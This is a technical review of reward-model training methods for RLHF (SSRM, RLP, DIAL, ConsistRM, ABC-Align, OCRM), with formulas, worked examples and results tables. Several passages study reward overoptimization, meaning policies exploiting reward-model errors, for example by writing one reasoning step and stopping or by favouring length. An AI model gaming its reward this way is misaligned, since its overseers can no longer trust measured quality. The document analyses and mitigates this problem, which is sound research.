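SSRM closed about three quarters of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. Llama reached 83.7% when trained on 175,000 labelled pairs without pseudo-labels, about the same as it reached with SSRM and a quarter as many labels.

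That result also means the last 525,000 labels added only 2.5 points. He et al. gave Llama one sixteenth of the labels because one quarter would have left little room for improvement. As in the LEASE experiments, a method looks good at saving labels when most of them weren't needed.

Some results also got worse, which the averages don't show. PairRM's accuracy on Chat Hard, one of the benchmark's four categories, fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues explain that the ordinary Chat category favours longer responses and Chat Hard favours simpler ones, so a small model that improves on one may get worse on the other. Gemma scored only 37.5% on Chat Hard even when trained with all the labels, so pseudo-labels can't be the only cause. But PairRM trained only on its own predictions, and these evidently made the problem worse.

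PairRM's accuracy on safety rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, which is harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that its original training lacked safety data, which the unlabelled pairs supplied. But PairRM produced the pseudo-labels itself, and it initially chose the wrong response in about 60% of the benchmark's safety pairs. Training on new kinds of request may have changed how it applied its existing preferences, but He and colleagues did not test this.

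Only one SSRM experiment trained a policy. The Gemma preference model labelled the same pairs of responses before and after SSRM. Each set of labels was then used to train a pretrained Gemma-2B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. Gemma-2B scored 1.41 before DPO, 1.76 when trained on the pre-SSRM labels and 2.29 when trained on the post-SSRM labels. SSRM therefore produced more useful labels, but all the pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the policy could not search for new responses that the preference model overrates.

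### Retraining on the current policy's responses

A policy that optimises a reward model soon produces responses unlike the ones people judged. When researchers trained a model with PPO on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from feedback, its average response more than doubled in length, but the reward model had learned from the shorter responses.

One remedy is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model periodically, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) retrain it without new labels in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. Their method, RLP, first trains a reward model and a policy in the usual way. The policy then generates ten responses to each of 20,000 unlabelled instructions. RLP retrains the reward model on these responses and the original 10,000 labelled pairs, then uses it to train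 a new policy. OCRM's evaluation includes RLP as a comparison.

RLP has two versions. The first learns a representation and guesses no preferences. It treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of the same thing, and trains their embeddings, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with the loss

$$L_M = -I(z_1; z_2) + D(z_1, z_2)$$

The term $I$ measures how much information the embeddings share, and $D$ is a symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions they are drawn from. Minimising the loss keeps what the two responses have in common and discards what differs. RLP adds this loss to the usual preference loss with a weight of 0.5.

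Lang and colleagues assume that the shared part is what matters for the task and that the rest is superficial. This is an odd assumption for a reward model, which has to tell two responses to the same instruction apart. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for topic and one for factual accuracy, with a correct response at (3, 1) and an incorrect one at (3, 0). The topic adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and only accuracy affects the comparison. Yet $L_M$ favours keeping the topic and removing accuracy. If it removed accuracy completely, the reward model would give both responses the same score. The preference loss counteracts this, but it is computed only on the old labelled responses.

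The synthetic-preference version of RLP does guess preferences. A separate language model groups the ten responses by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. The confidence is the largest group's share of the responses. If six of the ten explain the blue sky by scattered sunlight, the confidence is 0.6, which passes the threshold of 0.5. RLP then labels the highest-reward response in the largest group as preferred and a random response from the other groups as rejected.

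This method relies on self-consistency, the assumption that a model's most frequent answer is the most likely to be correct. It suits questions that have one right answer. Lang and colleagues found that open-ended instructions tend to fall below the confidence threshold; a request to suggest a fruit for a salad had a confidence of 0.2. But if six of ten responses repeat a common misconception, the synthetic label favours the misconception with a confidence of 0.6, the same as for a correct answer given six times.

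### How accurate the synthetic preferences were

Lang and colleagues tested both versions on LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They measured how often each policy's response beat an older OpenAI model's. Language models judged the responses, except in the second row, where people did.

| Benchmark | Instructions | PPO | RLP, representation | RLP, synthetic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
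| AlpacaFarm | 805 | 46.8% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 805 | 55.1% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| LLMBar | 100 | 47.5% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna | 80 | 57.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

Every comparison shows a gain, but the gains are small. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The improvement on Vicuna is four more wins, and AlpacaFarm includes instructions from the Vicuna set, so the two results aren't independent. Lang and colleagues took PPO's scores on AlpacaFarm from the benchmark's own paper.

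Their comparison of ways to create synthetic preferences is more informative because every policy in it went through the same retraining. They measured the labels' accuracy against AlpacaFarm's simulated judge.

| How the label was chosen | Label accuracy | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy judges two of its responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model ranks two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
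| Largest group, without a threshold | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, with the threshold | 59% | 50.2% |

Policies were better when the labels were more accurate, and the least accurate labels produced a policy slightly worse than plain PPO, so retraining alone doesn't explain the gain. The second row is also relevant to SSRM's reason for filtering, because the reward model trained on its own rankings without a threshold and the resulting policy still scored two points above PPO. That difference is close to the noise, but it doesn't support the idea that unfiltered pseudo-labels have no effect.

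Even the best synthetic labels were wrong 41% of the time. If the mistakes are random, the 41 wrong labels in every 100 pairs offset 41 of the right ones, which leaves a net signal of 18 pairs in the right direction. Systematic mistakes don't cancel in this way, and response length may be one source of them. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the reward model could learn to reward length. A test judged by language models might not reveal this. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such judges often favour long responses. The human judges also preferred RLP, but by only 2.3 points.

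### DIAL

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which trains a reward model on labelled responses from one source, such as English forums, and unlabelled responses from a target, such as Korean translations. The model learns to rank the labelled pairs while training also makes the embeddings of the two sets indistinguishable. DIAL doesn't guess preferences for the unlabelled responses or compare unlabelled responses to the same prompt. If good responses then have similar embeddings in both languages, the preferences learned in English should carry over to Korean.

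The language model turns each response into an embedding $z$. A linear layer computes the reward from $z$, and a second small network, the critic $d$, tries to tell source from target. The two play the game

$$\min_{\text{embedding}}\; \max_{d}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d(z)]$$

The critic learns to give high values to source responses and low values to target responses, while the embedding changes to shrink the gap between the two average values. A penalty stops the critic's output from changing too steeply. Under that restriction, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. If the source embeddings lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the target embeddings at 3 and 4, the points must move by 3 on average, so the distance is 3. At the same time,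 the reward layer and the embedding learn from the labelled pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss.

Wu and Choudhury tested the reward model in four settings, using Gemma-2B with three runs each. In the setting closest to SSRM, the model was trained on ten labelled examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones from the same safety dataset. Average accuracy rose from 84.5% with the ten labels alone to 92.0% with DIAL. A model trained on all the labels reached 99.9%, so good and bad responses in this dataset are easy to separate, which also makes the dataset well suited to matching. DIAL also raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in another language, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labels came from formally rewritten posts and the test used the originals.

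For policy training, Wu and Choudhury treated the old labelled responses as the source and the current policy's responses as the target. They used XSTest, whose prompts test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 rounds of PPO, the policy generated one response to each of 227 prompts, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. A larger language model classified the responses, and the true reward measured whether the policy complied or refused as it should.

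Wu and Choudhury's learning curves, over three runs, show that the policy learned faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is some of the most direct evidence that a policy's own unjudged responses can keep a reward model useful during training. However, DIAL also gave the reward model extra training on the old labels in every round, and no run included that extra training without the matching. Wu and Choudhury also halved DIAL's learning rates every five rounds, though they report that the same schedule did not help the baseline. The task has only two outcomes, comply or refuse, so the reward model has an unusually simple distinction to carry over.

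### When matching hides a difference in quality

Wu and Choudhury prove a bound on the reward model's error on the target. If the reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between responses, then

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \frac{K}{2}\, W$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between source and target responses. With a source error of 0.20, a $K$ of 1 and a distance of 0.3, the target error would be at most 0.35.

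But the proof only covers changes in the model's scores between source and target. It assumes that the person's ranking carries over, so the bound has no term for a change in that ranking. Suppose the new responses are almost identical to the old ones, except that one changed digit in a medicine's dose makes the better response the worse one. The distance is tiny and the bound stays low, but a model whose scores barely change would be wrong about nearly every pair. The bound also uses distances between the responses themselves, while training only shrinks distances between their embeddings.

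Matching can cause errors even when the person's standards stay the same, because it applies to the whole distribution, including the proportion of good responses. In a simplified case, suppose one feature of the embedding is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Each labelled pair contains one preferred and one rejected response, so the feature averages 0.5 over the labelled data. If the policy improves until 90% of its responses are good, the feature averages 0.9 over those responses. The critic can detect this gap of 0.4, and the embedding can close it by changing the feature from 1 to 0 for 40% of the policy's responses, even though they are good.

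The opposite case is more dangerous. If the policy finds a trick that the old labels never covered and 90% of its responses are bad, perfect matching would give 40% of them the features of good responses. The matching loss would penalise the difference the reward model needs to detect. DIAL limits this effect by giving the loss a low weight of 0.01, but the labelled pairs can't correct the effect because they contain no example of the trick.

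Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related problem, which they illustrate with a test where the model must pick the odd one out of five foods. If the labelled lists contain four fruits and one vegetable, the model can learn "not fruit" instead of "different from the rest". The embeddings of fruits and vegetables can then line up across source and target without the model learning the right rule. Over 20 combinations of food categories, DIAL raised accuracy from 32% to 56%, where guessing gives 20%, so the matching helped but often failed. They recommend more varied target data.

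The methods make different assumptions, so the same response can cause errors in each for a different reason. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The right answer is a short warning, but the policy usually writes a long reassurance.

| Method | Assumption about unjudged responses | How it could reward the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| SSRM | Confident predictions are mostly right | The old labels taught the model to favour long responses |
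| RLP, representation | Responses to one prompt share what matters | The embeddings of the warning and the reassurance move together |
| RLP, synthetic preferences | The most common meaning is the best one | Most of the ten responses are reassurances |
| DIAL | Good responses look alike in old and new data | Reassurances take on the features of good old responses |

A person who labelled one such pair could expose the mistake in every row.

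### Self-training without labels

*GRAM-R²* (2025) applies self-training on unlabelled data to a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a response. It claims to be the first work to use self-training for reward models, but SSRM had done so a year earlier, and SURF before that.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train their model without human labels. It writes eight critiques of each pair of responses, each ending with a vote of −1 for the first response or +1 for the second. The pair's pseudo-label depends on the sum of the average vote and the average of its pseudo-labels from earlier rounds. If five votes favour the first response and three the second, the average vote is −0.25. If the earlier pseudo-labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25 and the new label favours the second response. Training then rewards critiques that agree with the label and gives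 a small bonus to critiques that resemble the others.

For Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, average accuracy over five reward-model benchmarks was as follows:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with true labels | 72.5% |
| Majority vote only | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM without the earlier pseudo-labels | 70.4% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |

The gain disappeared without the memory of earlier pseudo-labels. Liang and colleagues attribute the weak result of plain majority voting to pseudo-labels that became increasingly biased late in training. A longer memory makes the labels more stable, but it can't correct an error present from the beginning.

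The claim that ConsistRM needs no human labels also needs qualifying. Liang and colleagues removed every training example on which all eight of the model's answers matched the true label, so the labels helped select the training data even though the model did not learn from them directly. The researchers tested the reward model only on benchmarks and did not train a policy with it.

*Co-RL* (2026) reports that a policy rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote collapses if training continues long enough. Because the reward comes from the policy itself, training can reinforce its biases and make its responses more alike. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares supervised and unsupervised versions of a reward model that scores each step of a solution. The policy learned to exploit both, but it did so much later with the unsupervised version and stayed closer to its starting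 point. It eventually wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. Overoptimization can therefore still happen when training without labels, but it doesn't always happen sooner than with them.

### Using a few labels to check many pseudo-labels

Most recent methods still use some human labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weaker language model learns from a labelled subset, such as 34,000 pairs, and then labels the rest for a stronger model. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) assigns pseudo-labels to unpaired responses, using the labelled pairs to set the threshold between good and bad. Training gradually shifts from the labelled pairs to the unpaired responses, and the paper reports the clearest advantage when labelled pairs are scarce. Many projects use labels from a separate AI judge, but these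 labels add outside information, so the projects don't test what unjudged responses can contribute by themselves.

Frankel and colleagues use the human labels to decide how far to trust the pseudo-labels. The model can also predict labels for pairs that people have judged, and its errors on those pairs give an estimate of its bias. Earlier methods subtract this estimate in full. But the estimate is noisy when there are few human labels, and more pseudo-labels can't remove that noise.

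ABC-Align accepts some bias in return for less noise. Let $B$ be the pseudo-labels' systematic error, measured by its effect on the average gradient. Let $S/n$ be the lowest variance an unbiased method can reach with $n$ human labels and unlimited pseudo-labels. The best weight on the human correction is then

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

and the expected squared error is $a^* S/n$. A weight of 1 removes the bias completely, and a weight of 0 relies on the pseudo-labels alone. With 100 labels and an $S$ of 1, the unbiased method has an error of 0.01. If $B$ is 0.05, the best weight is 0.2 and the error falls to 0.002. If $B$ is 0.3, the best weight is 0.9 and the error is 0.009, so the gain almost disappears. With 10,000 labels, even a $B$ of 0.05 calls for a weight of 0.96. As in the earlier example of the assumed 90% share, a biased guess is most useful when there are few labels.

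The true values of $B$ and $S$ are unknown, so ABC-Align adjusts the weights during training. In a test with controlled bias, it came to rely almost entirely on pseudo-labels when they were accurate, and on a mixture when they were biased. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier semi-supervised methods on reward-model training, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Two conditions limit how far this applies to the methods above. First, the pseudo-labelling model should not have trained on the human labels used to measure its bias, because it will look more accurate than it is on labels it has already fitted. Second, the theory assumes that judged and unjudged pairs come from the same distribution. RLP and DIAL violate that assumption because they retrain the reward model on responses from a changed policy, and the model's bias on the old pairs may be quite different from its bias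 on the new ones.

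## OCRM: reweighting old labels instead of using new responses

RLP and DIAL retrain the reward model on responses that nobody has judged, so each needs an assumption about how a person would judge them. OCRM, introduced in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), instead retrains the reward model on the old labelled pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write. It uses the new responses only to train the policy.

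### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

OCRM is meant to reduce overoptimization, the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes measuring overoptimization as the gap between the scores from the reward model in use and a separate reference model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimization to distribution shift, in which the reward model learns from one policy's responses and then scores responses from a policy that writes differently.

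Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the labelled responses and $\pi_i$ the current one. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average preference loss, on pairs that policy $\pi$ writes, of a reward model with parameters $\theta$. If $\theta^\circ$ minimises the loss on the old policy's pairs and $\theta^*$ minimises it on the current policy's pairs, then by definition

$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

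The estimate from ordinary training approaches $\theta^\circ$ as the number of labels grows, but updating the policy now requires $\theta^*$. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because it would not reach the right value even with unlimited data. The policy updates rely on the reward model, so they generally become inconsistent too.

This matters only if the reward model cannot represent the human reward exactly. Suppose a reward model can score summaries only by length. People prefer the longer of two short summaries because it leaves out less, and the shorter of two long ones because it rambles less. Suppose also that the summaries in each pair differ by ten words, and that 950 of 1,000 labelled pairs contain short summaries and 50 contain long ones. The model fits these labels best by predicting that people prefer the longer summary with probability 0.95.

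If the current policy writes long pairs 90% of the time, the best prediction for its pairs is 0.10. Predicting 0.95 instead raises the average loss on them from 0.33 to 2.70. Training on a million more labels from the old policy would still produce a prediction of 0.95.

A model that could learn a peak in the middle would fit both kinds of pair and need no correction. Language models are far more flexible than a straight line, so they have less to gain from the correction than this example suggests. Ackermann and colleagues assume that language models still generally fail to match the human reward, but don't measure by how much.

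### The weight of a pair

Importance weighting makes a sample from one distribution stand in for a sample from another. Each pair's loss is multiplied by the pair's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. For a prompt $s$, a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$, that ratio is

$$w = \frac{P(s)\,\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)}{P(s)\,\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}$$

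A pair's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The prompt's probability cancels because both policies receive the same prompts, and the preference's probability cancels because a person's judgement of two texts does not depend on which policy wrote them. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the preferred response and three times as likely to write the other, the pair has a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. Computing the weight requires no new responses or labels, only the two policies' probabilities for text already in the dataset.

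In the summary example, each short pair gets a weight of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and each long pair gets 0.90/0.05, or 18. The 950 short pairs then count for 100 in total and the 50 long ones for 900, so the reweighted model correctly predicts 0.10 using only the old labels.

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), an earlier method that reweights DPO's loss, weights a response by its probability under the current policy without dividing by its probability under the old one. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response. Suppose the old policy writes response A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.01, and the current policy writes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The correct weights are 1.5 for A and 10 for B, because B's probability has grown by a larger factor. WPO instead gives A three times the weight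 of B.

### When one pair outweighs the rest

Small changes in the policy compound over a response's tokens, as they did over the actions in a robot's segment. If the current policy is 5% more likely than the old one to write each of 100 tokens, the ratio for the response is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. If both responses in a pair have this ratio, the pair's weight is about 17,000. A pair of 100-token responses whose tokens are each 5% less likely under the current policy has a weight of about 0.00004. The first pair therefore counts for about 500 million times as much as the second, even though the text in both may look ordinary.

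The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted pairs would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of pairs when all the weights are equal. With 999 pairs of weight 1 and one pair of weight 17,000, it is about 1.1, so the reward model would learn almost entirely from a single answer. In the summary example, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 62. The correction is right on average, but it depends on so few pairs that a few careless answers could change the result.

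Theorem 1 of the OCRM paper shows the same problem. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters fitted to $N$ reweighted pairs. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no pair's loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak R_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathfrak R_N$ measures the reward model's flexibility, as in the bound for LEASE, and typically shrinks as $N$ grows. For a fixed $W$, the error therefore goes to zero with enough labels, which ordinary training cannot promise. But both terms grow in proportion to the largest weight. With the 278,496 labelled pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used, a $C$ of 3 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the second term is 0.015 for a $W$ of 1 and 0.28 for a $W$ of 18. For a $W$ of 17,000 it is about 260, which is useless, since the loss can't exceed 3. If the largest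 weight grows tenfold, it takes a hundred times as many labels to keep this term the same.

(The theorem also treats the weights as fixed in advance. In OCRM they depend on the labels, because the current policy trained on a reward model fitted to them.)

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) estimate that, in a fairly general setting, reweighting needs about $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplied the samples. OCRM's dataset has about 270,000 labelled pairs, or $e^{12.5}$, so it would support a divergence of about 12.5 per pair, or 6.3 per response. Ackermann and colleagues plot their policies on a divergence scale that runs to 80 per response. At 20 per response, the divergence per pair is 40, and exact reweighting would need more than $10^{17}$ labelled pairs.

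### Flattening

When the sample is too small, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests either collecting more samples or tempering, which brings the two distributions closer together. OCRM does something similar to tempering. It flattens the weights by raising each one to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight of 17,000 becomes about 2.7, and the effective sample size in the example with 999 ordinary pairs rises from 1.1 to 997.

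Flattening the weights introduces bias, because they no longer represent the current policy's pairs. In the summary example, the best prediction for the current policy is 10%.

| Exponent $\eta$ | Weight of a short pair | Weight of a long pair | Effective sample size | Predicted preference for the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 18 | 62 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 271 | 59% |
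| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 980 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1,000 | 95% |

At 0.1, most of the correction has gone, and at 0.001 the result is practically the same as with no weights at all.

Ackermann and colleagues used a flattening exponent of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. They also used relative weights, which replace the old policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% the old policy's probability and 10% the current policy's. This caps the ratio at 10 before flattening. With both techniques, the pair with a raw weight of 17,000 gets a weight of 1.002, and a pair that the current policy is 17,000 times less likely to write than the old policy gets 0.99.

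They suggest that for responses of 106 tokens, an exponent of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. In the example with a ratio of 1.05 per token, that mean is 1.05, but the exponent gives only 1.01. These weights hardly distinguish one pair from another, and the theorem guarantees a vanishing error only for unflattened weights.

### The staged procedure

In principle, the reward model should be refitted after every policy update, because each update changes the weights. That would take far too much computation, so OCRM works in stages:

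1. Sample pairs of responses from the initial policy, collect labels, and train a reward model with all weights equal to 1.
2. Train the policy on the reward model's scores for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute each labelled pair's probability under the current policy, and retrain the reward model with the new weights.
4. Reset the value function, which predicts the reward to expect, and the optimiser's running averages, because both depend on the old reward model.
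5. Repeat from step 2.

The second step includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy. The reference usually stays the same throughout training. In OCRM, each stage uses the policy from the end of the previous stage as its reference, on the grounds that the retrained reward model should be most accurate there.

Three stages of OCRM took 653 minutes on eight graphics processors, compared with 549 minutes for the same amount of ordinary PPO training. Computing the weights took about ten minutes each time, and retraining the reward model took 42. Generating responses for the policy took most of the rest.

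### Results against PPO, DPO, WPO and RLP

Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human summaries, and on a version of AlpacaFarm restricted to short texts. A reward model with eight billion parameters, rather than people, labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this setup in 2023 to study overoptimization cheaply. The table shows how often each policy's response beat the dataset's reference response. In the table, RLP refers to its version with synthetic preferences.

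| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
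| RLP | 57.1% | 72.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

The first column is the most reliable because it averages three runs. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for three-stage OCRM and 2.7 for PPO, so the gap of almost 11 points between them is unlikely to be chance. The other columns come from single runs, so three-stage OCRM's leads on AlpacaFarm, about three points over PPO and one or two over the best other method, could easily be noise.

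RLP is the comparison closest to this report's question because it trains the reward model on the new responses that OCRM leaves out. It did worse than OCRM in all four settings and worse than plain PPO in three. However, its results on TL;DR with Pythia 1B varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own implementation of RLP because they found no public code.

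When GPT-4.1 Nano, a general language model, supplied both the labels and the final judgements, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two-stage OCRM won 62.9% and three-stage OCRM won 70.4%. OCRM still beat PPO with smaller labelled datasets, but DPO and WPO beat both when labels were few. In a single run on TL;DR, a fourth stage raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it to 74.9%. Retraining the reward model more often made the final policy worse, possibly because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

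### How much the weights contributed

The weights were almost equal, so something else may explain much of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues ran two partial versions of OCRM, once each, on TL;DR with Pythia 1B. Both versions kept the first reward model throughout.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value function | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference at each stage | 67.5% |
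| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference without retraining the reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two-stage OCRM gained over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. Using three stages added another three points, which is more suggestive of a benefit from retraining but still comes from one run. A weaker KL penalty throughout training also improved PPO, but not to OCRM's level.

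No version retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the effect of the weights can't be separated from the effect of retraining. Retraining could help even without weights, because by the end of a stage the policy has learned to exploit one reward model's errors, and a newly trained model may not share all of them.

A test of different exponents also gives little sign that the weights matter. With relative weighting switched off, two-stage OCRM won 74.3% of comparisons at an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. If reweighting were the main source of the gain, stronger weights should make a consistent difference, at least until their variance became a problem.

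The same three researchers and a new co-author later studied the change of reference separately in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). They equated it with the partial version above and tested it on TL;DR with a tuned penalty and GRPO, a relative of PPO. The change raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, again with the original reward model. They argue that long training against a nearby reference leads the policy to regions where small changes hardly affect the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate.

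With Qwen 1.5B, however, changing the reference did not help (82.5% before, 82.0% after), whereas OCRM had raised the same model from 80.5% to 89.6%. The two results are not directly comparable because the training algorithms and penalties differed, but retraining the reward model may still provide some benefit.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added OCRM to a variant of GRPO on the same task. In a single run with OCRM, the win rate at the end of training was 57.6%, compared with 21.0% without it. But the policy trained without OCRM had peaked at 55.8% before deteriorating. In that experiment, OCRM mostly prevented a collapse, and stopping early would have given nearly as high a win rate.

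The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in which the policy picks a point in a square and the reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model had only four hidden units, far too few to represent that reward, and the weights were not flattened. PPO's true reward rose and then fell, while OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three stages. These conditions suit importance weighting unusually well. The initial policy sampled from the whole square, and even a corner had about 4% of the density at the centre, so the labelled data included examples near wherever the policy went next.

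In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply importance weighting to DPO and similar methods. They likewise attribute much of the overoptimization in these methods to the mismatch between the old data and the current policy. They report that their method handles the high variance of the importance ratios and outperforms other ways of restraining the policy.

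### Responses the old data do not contain

Importance weighting requires that the old policy could have written anything the current one writes. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every possible response a probability above zero, but a finite dataset from the old policy may still contain no example of what the current policy writes.

Suppose the old policy writes a pair of long summaries once in a million pairs, and the current policy does so 90% of the time. A dataset of 278,496 pairs from the old policy then has a 76% chance of containing no long pair, and reweighting can't make up for the missing examples. If one long pair does appear, it gets a weight of 900,000, which is 97% of the total. The label on that pair then determines what the reward model learns about almost everything the current policy writes.

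The effective sample size doesn't reveal missing examples. In a dataset without long pairs, every short pair has a weight of 0.1, and the effective sample size is still the full 278,496. The average of the raw weights is a better warning, because it should be close to 1 in a large, representative sample and is only 0.1 here. Flattening with an exponent of 0.001 makes every weight 0.998, so the average no longer reveals the problem.

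In such a case, the reward model still scores the new responses by extrapolating from the old ones, as it would without OCRM. OCRM avoids the errors that RLP and DIAL can introduce because it requires no assumptions about how people would judge the new responses. For the same reason, it cannot reveal that people dislike a trick the old policy never tried. Detecting this requires new queries about the current policy's behaviour, as in QPA.

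OCRM also needs the old policy's probability for every labelled response. These probabilities are easy to get when a developer samples all the pairs from a known model, but many preference datasets mix responses from several models or from people, and those probabilities may be impossible to recover. Ackermann and colleagues leave that case to future work.

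## How the methods compare when others rerun them

The table lists the main algorithms covered so far. In the third column, "both" means that unqueried trajectories train the policy and also change the reward model's parameters.

| Method | What it does with unqueried trajectories | What they train | Assumption | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson et al. (2012) | Simulates them to choose queries, then discards them | Neither | Distance between trajectories reflects what the expert wants | A poor distance measure |
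| Wirth et al. (2016) | Stores every step to estimate values | Policy | Reward is a weighted sum of known features | Few answers |
| Christiano et al. (2017) | Uses them for one policy update | Policy | The reward changes little during an update | Behaviour that the labels never covered |
| PEBBLE | Stores and relabels them | Policy | The reward model can score old behaviour | Wrong rewards far from any label |
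| QPA | Relabels them but favours recent ones | Policy | Current behaviour matters most | A reward that goes out of date |
| PoLiCER | Favours likely behaviour in queries and resets networks | Policy | The critic shows when to reset | Guidance that is too local |
| SURF | Adds pseudo-labels to confident pairs | Both | Confident predictions are mostly right | Mistakes that reinforce themselves |
| REED | Predicts the next state | Both | Similar outcomes deserve similar rewards | Details that prediction ignores |
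| Action distance | Counts steps between states | Both | Nearby states deserve similar rewards | Sudden changes in reward |
| LEASE | Imagines new pairs and pseudo-labels them | Reward model | Confident models that agree are right | Wrong labels, impossible movements |
| DTR | Imitates whole recorded trajectories | Policy | Recorded sequences are safer than joined ones | Good combinations it misses |
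| SSRM | Adds pseudo-labels and retrains from scratch | Reward model | Confident predictions are mostly right | Biases in the original labels |
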